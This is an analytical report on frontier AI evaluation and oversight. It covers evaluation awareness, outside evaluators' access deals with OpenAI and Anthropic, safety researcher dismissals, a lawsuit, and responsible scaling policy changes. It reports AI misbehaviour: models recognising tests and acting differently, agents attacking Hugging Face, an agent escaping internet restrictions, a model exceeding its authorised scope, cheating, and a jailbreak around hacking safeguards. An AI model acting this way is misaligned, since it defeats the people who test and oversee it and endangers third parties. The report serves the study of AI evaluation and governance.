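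Defenders can answer that testers don't have to keep building the same kind of test. They can study one long real-world task closely instead of building hundreds of tasks. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is precise enough for a developer to train on, and that a one-time real-world project is harder to train for. However, because the internet keeps changing, the same project a year later is no longer the same test.

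Evaluators could also look inside the model. Anthropic searched Mythos Preview's internal activity for signs that it recognised a test without mentioning it, and found them in 6.5% of cases. The model mentioned the test in only 0.8%. In Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic has also suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators now need tools like these, and it would be one of the organisations to receive them. Its argument is still strong, because a test based only on a model's words would have missed most of those cases. But nobody knows how many cases the tools themselves miss. Researchers built the detectors from contrasting examples, so the detectors may miss awareness that takes an unfamiliar form.

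AI can help with the labour. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, AI agents found 200 broken tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI says such a check would have been too costly to do at scale until recently. Automated evaluators are less dependable when the question is whether models are hiding something. The Hugging Face investigators discovered this when they had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack.

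Evaluators can also borrow from older sciences. Orallo and some psychologists have adapted methods from psychological testing to predict how models will do on many different tasks. Researchers at UK AISI have begun to write down their hypotheses before they run an experiment. The history of ape-language research also gives some hope, since Terrace corrected that field with video recordings and careful counting, which needed no great breakthrough.

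Critics can reasonably object to that last example, because chimpanzees became no cleverer in the more than ten years between the first lessons with Washoe and Terrace's results, and they could not read about the tests. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text that can include benchmark questions, and Hobbhahn describes an OpenAI model that claimed to recognise particular evaluation tasks.

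Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when models believe that nobody is watching. Limited time also makes evaluation harder. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, had only four business days with Astra.

A test's useful life and the time it takes to build would show whether it lasts long enough to matter. Other quantities would show whether tests are becoming more accurate. One is how much an estimate changes when it is recalculated under a different but equally defensible scoring rule. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate was more than twenty times the lowest, and that ratio should fall close to one as the science matures. Another is how much a model's score rises in the year after its first evaluation, without further training, as outsiders find better ways to use it. If that rise shrinks from one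 generation of models to the next, testers are getting better at drawing out what models can do.

Researchers could also repeat the o3 experiment on each new model. If removing remarks about being tested changes the model's behavior less and less, evaluation awareness may be coming under control. But models may instead be recognizing tests without remarking on it, so researchers would also have to repeat the experiment on the models' internal activity.

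The most direct approach would be to measure how often evaluators catch a model that is hiding a dangerous skill. A developer could train some models to hide one, mix them with ordinary models and give them all to evaluators who don't know which is which. Models trained to hide a skill may be easier to catch than a model that learned to do so by itself, so a high detection rate would not prove much, but defenders would find a low one hard to explain away. If evaluators caught only 40% of the planted models, a regulator who put the chance of danger at 20% before testing would still have to put it at 13% or more after a pass.

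## How far developers can be trusted to test and report

Giving evaluators models with deliberately hidden skills would show how well they find those skills when they have the right models and enough time. Ordinarily the developer decides which models evaluators can test and for how long, and it does most of the testing itself. Trusting a developer may mean trusting it to test hard enough to find a danger, to report what it finds, or to let outsiders check, and a developer may do well on one of these but badly on another.

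### Why good faith is not enough

Thorough testing takes time, and if it finds a problem, the developer has to delay the release or pay for safeguards. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its newest models, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. One tester called this reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, while OpenAI said it still prioritised safety through automated tools and tests of near-final models. METR had a similar complaint about o3, saying in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* that it expected higher scores with more elicitation effort. OpenAI points out that it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and that it arranged a broad set of independent tests for GPT-5.

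Hiring honest staff doesn't solve this problem, because nobody can say when elicitation is finished. Suppose a model can do something dangerous with the right setup, and each week of work has a 30% chance of finding that setup. A team that stops after two weeks will miss it 49% of the time, and a team that continues for six weeks will miss it 12% of the time. An honest team could still stop after two weeks to meet a launch date.

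Reporting can also become biased without anyone intending it. Staff who see an alarming score will probably check whether the grader was broken or the question badly worded, but they have less reason to recheck a reassuring score. The test from the previous section flags 80% of dangerous models, and a regulator using it would estimate a 5% chance that a model that passes is dangerous. If staff recheck every alarm and wrongly explain away a quarter of the genuine ones, the detection rate falls to 60%. The estimate for a model that passes then rises to about 9%, even if the rechecks also catch every false alarm.

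Anthropic miscounted an answer in its survey on automated research, which may be a small example of the problem with developers reporting their own results. The error favoured the company's conclusion, though a single error proves nothing about motive.

Letting outsiders check a model puts trade secrets at risk, because some of the facts that matter most for judging it are also valuable to competitors. A company might therefore request the same redaction to protect a training method or to hide an embarrassing result, and someone reading the redacted text cannot tell which.

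### What partial access could verify

METR later described its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude, in 2023, as informal pilots or research collaborations, not audits, and said they did not provide "meaningful oversight". It worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect a release. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had access to the final version, which had improvements relevant to the abilities METR was testing.

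In a 2024 online exchange about Anthropic's policy, a defender of the company called strong third-party audit "a fabricated option" because no outsider seemed able to perform one. A critic replied that Anthropic could give METR better access and let it publish. METR's side said its capacity was limited, but companies' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck. Anthropic has since shared much more, so we can now see what greater access achieved.

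METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage. METR read the unredacted report, a critical review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. It interviewed key employees. It also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or its supporting documents.

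Because METR had both versions, it could confirm that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the public text and that the stated reasons were fair. It could also criticise Anthropic's analysis. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR thought the model could still be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not expose. METR considered this unlikely and agreed that the overall risk was low.

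An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 and 3, after Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The fixes improved the risk report, but readers of the final review learn less about how careful the company was before anyone checked its work.

METR could not verify many of Anthropic's answers. It said it had to assume good faith, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. It could publish the questions on its assurance checklist but not Anthropic's replies.

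The later reviews improved the procedure by letting Anthropic correct its report without erasing the criticism. METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted report to review Anthropic's case on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and it published separate reviews of the February and March versions. In May, METR found the argument on automated research inadequate. It again published its original review beside an updated one, and recommended the original to readers.

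However, METR did less to check withheld evidence in May than it had in 2025. It had seen only some of the non-public evidence that Anthropic's argument drew on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) says that it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

The same month, METR reported on the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which a regulator would want when deciding where to send inspectors. According to a reader's comment below the report, a footnote acknowledges that any company could have left the process silently and that METR had held back unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships. METR stood by its conclusions but called for clearer standards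 on what companies must disclose.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Other ideas under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

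Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. However, it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only redaction of confidential information, not approval over full reports. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

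Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR alone at the top. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is at the bottom and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI announced its agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

The table's information on Anthropic comes from NDTV and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Its information on OpenAI comes mainly from Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the announcements at length, and HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

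| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams; customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits | Apollo Research: whether models could covertly work against OpenAI. METR: misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring. Transluce: OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire: the internals of models in training |
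| Duration | News reports give none | Four months for Apollo Research; news reports give none for the others |
| Choice of staff interviewed | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves the staff whom Apollo Research and Transluce may interview |
| Internal messages | News reports mention internal tools but not messages | No access to Slack, according to a critic |
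| Redaction | Only in narrowly defined categories; METR may dispute a redaction in public | For Apollo Research, confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; it may explain the effect |
| Right to publish | No prior approval and no veto | Apollo Research will publish two reports, with a restriction on what staff tell it; Goodfire will publish some findings but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
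| Payment | METR accepts none for risk assessments | METR's policy is the same; news reports do not give terms for the others |

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitor was switched off during a training run. Under the restriction on staff interviews, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing a rumour or one person's mistake, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether the evidence most likely to surprise it is published.

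On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack. If an OpenAI employee who is not on Apollo Research's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, found a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

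OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and can obtain statements about what they learn informally. The company presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

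The lack of standards could explain why the four organisations' terms differ, but Altman himself chose employee-level access as the standard. Employees don't normally need a list of approved colleagues, so the announced terms fall short of the pledge. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the programme, because OpenAI started it voluntarily and he considers the partners credible. METR can also set its own priorities and test checkpoints within the training run OpenAI selected, which is far more than it could do with GPT-4.

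Anthropic's written terms from October are better, but the public has not yet seen a report produced under them. METR's heavily redacted November study of the company's pace came from a separate, earlier arrangement, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The first report under the October terms will show whether "narrowly defined" redactions leave more of the evidence visible.

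### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the three safety researchers it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In a longer statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders said that the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described, but gave no details of it. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said that OpenAI does not dismiss people for that.

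Korbak says a manager told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking intellectual property. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three also denied being the source of a news article about security concerns at OpenAI, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers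 for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

Both accounts could be at least partly true. Someone whose job is to brief outsiders could break a confidentiality rule in doing so, and a company could enforce the rule more strictly against an employee it finds troublesome. No public evidence settles what happened.

Even if OpenAI was entirely right, the dismissals create a problem for anyone who relies on staff interviews, because employees who don't know which remark to an evaluator could end their careers have good reason to say little. The researchers said in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid to speak freely. A written rule about what staff may discuss, set before the interview, would help both sides. METR proposed private interviews on 14 October, but Apollo Research's terms let OpenAI choose whom to interview.

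Korbak had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. This has not fully happened, since OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, but the work is narrower than METR wanted.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the day it announced its outside assessors. He alleges that the company endangered the public by failing to secure and monitor its testing, and that it made deceptive promises about safety. He says in the complaint that the true extent of any violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (quoted in Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

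Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the number comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on any of the claims. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address misaligned behaviour.

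If proven, the allegations would be strong evidence against relying on developers' own assurances. For now, the suit mostly shows how hard it is to reward honesty. The state is using OpenAI's own count of incidents against it, and another developer's lawyers might conclude that counting less carefully is safer. But a court, unlike an invited evaluator, can compel a company to produce documents and testimony. The threat of a lawsuit could also make a misleading public statement riskier than an embarrassing one. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether judges and prosecutors are more lenient with companies that report their own failures than with those that conceal them.

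### Who pays the evaluators

METR has funding commitments of about $71 million, so it can do without fees from the companies it reviews. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, which include the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic says evaluators must be independent of the developer. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* interprets this as ruling out, for example, owning the developer's shares or receiving its funding.

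METR avoids the simplest conflict of interest by refusing fees, but it still needs access to models and computing power, which OpenAI supplied free for the Hugging Face investigation. Of the 22 risk assessments METR lists, 19 are partnerships with a company. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights are public. A donor-funded evaluator can keep working if any one company stops cooperating, but if they all do, it cannot test the most advanced unreleased models.

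If donors also fund lobbying for more evaluation, as Leicht complained they do, they might push findings toward alarm instead of reassurance. Publishing the methods and raw results would protect readers against either bias, if the developer permitted it.

Goodfire has a different relationship with OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks its work for the company looks much like contracting, since it will help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down an acquisition offer from OpenAI of more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence. Debugging may make the models safer, but it is not an external check on OpenAI.

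### Unwelcome findings

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in exchange for their privileged access. Some critics go further and argue that an evaluator who depends on access cannot be independent.

Taken literally, that claim is false. METR said publicly that it had too little time with o3, and it criticised Anthropic's risk reports in both May and November. Its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and on the Hugging Face attack were also unwelcome to OpenAI. OpenAI still signed a new agreement with METR in November, and Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access five months after the May review.

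But telling a developer that its argument is weak harms it much less than telling it to withdraw a product. In both the 2025 sabotage review and the May 2026 review, METR criticised the reasoning and then agreed that the risk was low. METR may have been right to agree, and its own tests supported that conclusion in the May review. Still, these cases cannot show what an evaluator would publish, or what access it would keep afterwards, if it concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

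METR and Redwood Research also acknowledged that they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions was lost. But The Indian Express reported that they acknowledged making judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting partly out of worry that they might deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

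Depending on developers for access has not stopped evaluators from publishing criticism, but evaluators say it has affected how they present it. A reader can reasonably trust METR's statements of fact and assume that its tone is a little kinder than it would be if the company had to give it access.

### What evaluators still have to take on trust

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that Anthropic weakens its own case by comparing METR to resident bank examiners, because large banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades.

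How well a small team can check an agent's records without relying on AI depends on how rare the misbehaviour is. If 1% of the records show misbehaviour, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and six people can read 300 records. If the rate is one in 100,000, they need about 300,000 records for the same chance and have to let AI do most of the reading. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt found that AI agents' analysis in the Hugging Face investigation was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

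More staff and better tools would reduce this problem, but they would not help if the records the evaluators sample from are incomplete. At OpenAI, the Hugging Face investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They could notice those gaps because they already had part of the set. If nobody mentioned an entire training run, evaluators would have no partial records to show them that anything was missing.

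A developer can leave something out without intending to deceive anyone. The OpenAI leaders who dealt with the July outage, for instance, did not know about the message board that another team had seen. If an evaluator had asked those leaders for everything relevant, they could have answered honestly and still omitted it. An evaluator who could read internal messages, or talk to any willing engineer, would have been more likely to learn about the board. The terms on staff and messages are therefore more important than they look in the table, because they determine whether outsiders can discover records they did not know to request.

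Evaluators with good access can check a developer's arguments, repeat its tests and compare what different people say. Even with the same access as employees, they still have to trust that the company has not kept relevant work from them, because employees don't see everything either. The public has to trust the evaluators about whatever the company redacts. Evaluators and the public also depend on the company to keep cooperating after a damaging report, because no law requires it to invite the evaluators back.

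## Whether test results ever bind a developer

An evaluator can find and publish a danger without changing what the developer does. The ControlAI adviser who wants to reverse the burden of proof says that, as far as he knows, no company "was ever forced in any way as the result of external Evaluations", and he believes nobody has ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model before its deployment. He seems to have written this in early 2026, since he told a reader that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic a year earlier. Most of the cases below happened later.

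His claim covers only outside evaluators and the period before release. It leaves out developers' tests of their own models, restrictions after release, and voluntary changes by developers. Within those limits, he seems to be right. METR found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate in May 2026 and caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in June, but neither finding visibly changed a release. Developers do most of the testing, though, so it matters more whether their own results bind them.

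A test result binds a developer if it makes the developer act differently from how it otherwise would have. Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 1 June, and a test shows that the model is good at hacking. If the company still launches on 1 June, with a filter it had already decided to install, the result has not changed what it did. If it launches in August instead, the result may have caused the delay, or the data centre may have been late. Outsiders cannot observe what the company would have done without the test, so the best available evidence is what the company gave up and whether something else explains it.

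A test result can lead a developer to add safeguards, restrict access, delay a release, or cancel it. Each step usually costs the developer more than the one before, although a filter that annoys good customers for years could cost more than a week's delay.

### The record from May 2025 to September 2026

The entries on OpenAI below come from its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, its *Path to Astra*, and August and September 2026 reports by Reuters, Axios, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India.

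| Date | What was found | Who found it | What changed | What it cost | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that its models gave novices little help with biological weapons | Anthropic | Filters on questions and answers; tighter security | Work in many departments; some harmless requests blocked | Anthropic narrowed the security standard that month |
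| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex might have reached OpenAI's "High" level for hacking | OpenAI | OpenAI treated it as High, as a precaution | Little that outsiders could see; the launch went ahead | The precaution was cheap |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking | Anthropic | Anthropic restricted access | Sales to everyone else | Scarce computing power; publicity |
| August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was "Critical" for hacking | OpenAI | It paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter controls | Research time | The Hugging Face attack in July |
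| August 2026 | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Two-week pause in training models for deployment; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Research time | An incident, not a test result |
| September 2026 | Astra was Critical | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards; the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and a small group gets the full abilities | About 20% of compute for new monitoring; some sales | The Hugging Face attack |
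| September 2026 | An agent in training got past internet restrictions on 20 September | OpenAI | It stopped that run and paused other work with tools on its most capable models | Training time | An incident, not a test result |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI | It shelved the public release planned for October | A new product | Public scrutiny after the incidents |

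No outside evaluator appears in the third column. Hugging Face is listed there, but it was the victim of an attack and was not testing anyone's model.

OpenAI paused training twice, both times in response to incidents rather than evaluation scores. One pause came after agents taking part in an evaluation attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped because the agents had broken into another company, which their scores would not have shown. Reports disagree about which incident led to the September pause. Press Trust of India tied it to an agent that escaped its restrictions on 20 September, while Associated Press tied it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

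### Safeguards that came from a test

In the oldest and best-documented case, Anthropic switched on its precautionary safeguards for biology, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), because its models were passing most of the tests it could run quickly. Anthropic says it could do this alone and at "reasonable costs".

Holden Karnofsky, who has worked full-time on Anthropic's policy since January 2025, thinks the company would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their restrictions, without something like that policy. Researchers developed the filters that protect the models largely because of pressure from the policy. Engineers then had to build the filters into the product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Karnofsky expects that without a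 goal the whole company had publicly accepted, only some teams would have made this work a priority, and the protection would have been weak.

He helped invent these policies, so he has a reason to think they work. But his account is specific, and he admits he is unsure whether the filters were worth all the effort. He is less enthusiastic about the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing theft of a model's weights, partly by limiting how much data could leave its systems at once, and he worries that duller security work suffered.

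On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the security half of the standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. The company reasoned that the danger came from many people reaching an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of a few employees. This is sensible, but the timing lets critics say that Anthropic weakened the requirement just before meeting it. Karnofsky says that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. One reading required security that would stop even technical employees with access from stealing a model, which was unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic probably met the easier reading even without its new limits on outgoing data. The test result therefore bound the company much more clearly on filters than on security.

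### Restricted and shelved models

Restricting Claude Mythos Preview was probably a bigger sacrifice, because it kept a leading model from most paying customers. No threshold in Anthropic's policy required the restriction, since the February version covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research, but not hacking. So Anthropic seems to have acted on its own judgement of what the model could do.

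The restriction could also have less flattering explanations. A company short of computing power loses less by turning customers away, and withholding a model as too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of attention. The restriction was also short-lived for the general public. By June, Anthropic was offering everyone Fable 5, which Bove (2026) calls the company's most powerful model, with safeguards against some kinds of hacking.

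OpenAI's designations show that a high danger level has little to do with whether the company stops a release. Two days after declaring Astra Critical, OpenAI began releasing it, first to selected organisations and then, over the following days, to ordinary subscribers. A defender can answer that this is how an if-then commitment should work, since the company had spent August on the safeguards. That answer is fair if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI also judged whether they were.

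The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a test result keeping a model off the market. The Wall Street Journal reported that internal tests had led to the decision, according to a Reuters story of 28 September. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny by then. It had just paused training for the second time in two months, and Anthropic's chief executive was calling on the whole industry to slow down, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Shelving the successor also left OpenAI with its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than four weeks.

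The strength of the evidence also depends on what the tests found. An agent that exceeds its instructions is dangerous, but it is also a bad product, because few companies want software that does things they haven't authorised. Many customers would pay for hacking ability or biological knowledge, however, so a result that keeps a model with either one off the market is better evidence that the developer put safety ahead of sales.

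### The suspension of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the department used export controls meant for national security, and the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone late that night. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

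According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said that officials' concern about a possible way to jailbreak Fable 5 prompted the order. The jailbreak would have bypassed safeguards that limited the model's use for certain hacking tasks, such as finding holes in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

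Somebody must have found or suspected the jailbreak, and looking for jailbreaks is a kind of testing, but the reports don't identify who it was or whether a formal evaluation played any part. If an outside tester found it, this case is the closest thing to a counterexample to the ControlAI adviser's claim, although it came after release and after he wrote. No published threshold triggered the suspension.

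Politics may have contributed to the order, since the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA. However, DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which fits a wider concern about the newest models better than a grudge against Anthropic.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says that Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime. According to Bove, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. An outsider can learn very little from that statement about what was wrong or how it was fixed.

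A government order took a company's best models away from every customer in one evening, which no test result in the table had done. That supports critics who say that power matters more than measurement. It also shows the weakness of using power without publishing measurements, because outsiders could not check whether the danger justified the shutdown or whether the repair was adequate. Anthropic's later draft bill would leave such orders to a judge.

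The suspension also makes the later cases harder to interpret. After 12 June, every American developer knew that the federal government could shut down a model overnight. A company that withheld a model in September might have been responding to its test results, to the fear of another order, or both. Only the first three cases in the table avoid this problem.

### What Anthropic promised, and what it took back

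Developers once made promises stronger than anything in the table. Anthropic's September 2023 policy committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet its own safety requirements.

One critic argued that no test could really force Anthropic to stop, because the security requirements were a list of measures it could carry out whenever it liked. A defender replied that if a dangerous model arrived before the measures were ready, Anthropic would have to wait for them. Both were right about the early levels, where the promise to wait could delay the company only for as long as a competent team needed to finish the list. At the higher levels, nobody knew how to build the safeguards, so the same promise could halt the company for several years.

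The policy's changelog, which Anthropic prints at the end of version 3.0, shows how the requirements developed.

| Version | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | The maximum time between full tests doubled from three months to six; the sixfold buffer disappeared | Frequent tests left too little time for better ones; the science could not support a precise buffer |
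| 2.0, October 2024 | Signs that a model could copy itself and survive alone led to more tests instead of automatic safeguards | At the level first chosen, this ability did not need the stronger safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Jailbreaks were the more likely route to harm |
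| 3.0, February 2026 | Plans and recommendations replaced the promise to stop | A lone halt could make the world less safe |

Some changes made Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy stricter. Version 2.0 added a threshold for automated AI research and required Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, rather than only run tests chosen in advance. In May 2025, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that commitment nine months later, and by July 2026 it had revised the policy four more times.

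Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if a model could help a team with experts and moderate resources make a weapon far worse than Covid-19, Anthropic promises to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request and to share with policymakers its ideas for detecting such an attack. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not jailbreak or steal the model. That would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American think tank. The old policy would have made Anthropic wait until it had adequate protection, but the new one lets it continue with the lesser safeguards and publish an account of the gap.

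### When rivals are careless

OpenAI's policy and Anthropic's old policy both had clauses that let the company take account of weaker safeguards at other developers. Anthropic's current policy has an appendix on competitors and still promises to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models. In version 3.0, that means roughly models that could double the pace of AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are worse. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a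 significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Anthropic has not promised to wait in the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Suppose there are four competitors and each has an 80% chance of having strong safety measures, independently of the others. The chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so in most cases Anthropic's promise to match them would not apply.

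The clause could still help if all the leading companies adopted it and could check one another, since none would gain by being first to cut corners. But Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of intentions, and says solving the coordination problem would take a different kind of mechanism.

### The case for dropping the promise

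Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful developers determine the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. He says a voluntary pause was never a central aim of these policies. He doubts that such a policy would make any leading company slow down significantly and unilaterally, and he thinks a company that tried would look deluded and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. The company might also lack good evidence for its alarm. Nine months after switching on the ASL-3 safeguards, and despite paying for a large laboratory trial, Anthropic still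 could not make a compelling case that the biological risk was high.

Karnofsky also says that the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. GovAI lists this reason alongside the problem of acting alone. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Declaring that a model had crossed one could have obliged the company to stop, so people felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself, though he does not think they made any unreasonable decisions.

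A little arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Say that declaring a threshold crossed costs the company *C*, that failing to declare a real crossing does it damage *D*, and that its staff put the probability of a crossing at *p*. Declaring is worthwhile only if *p* × *D* is greater than *C*, so:

declare if *p* > *C*/*D*

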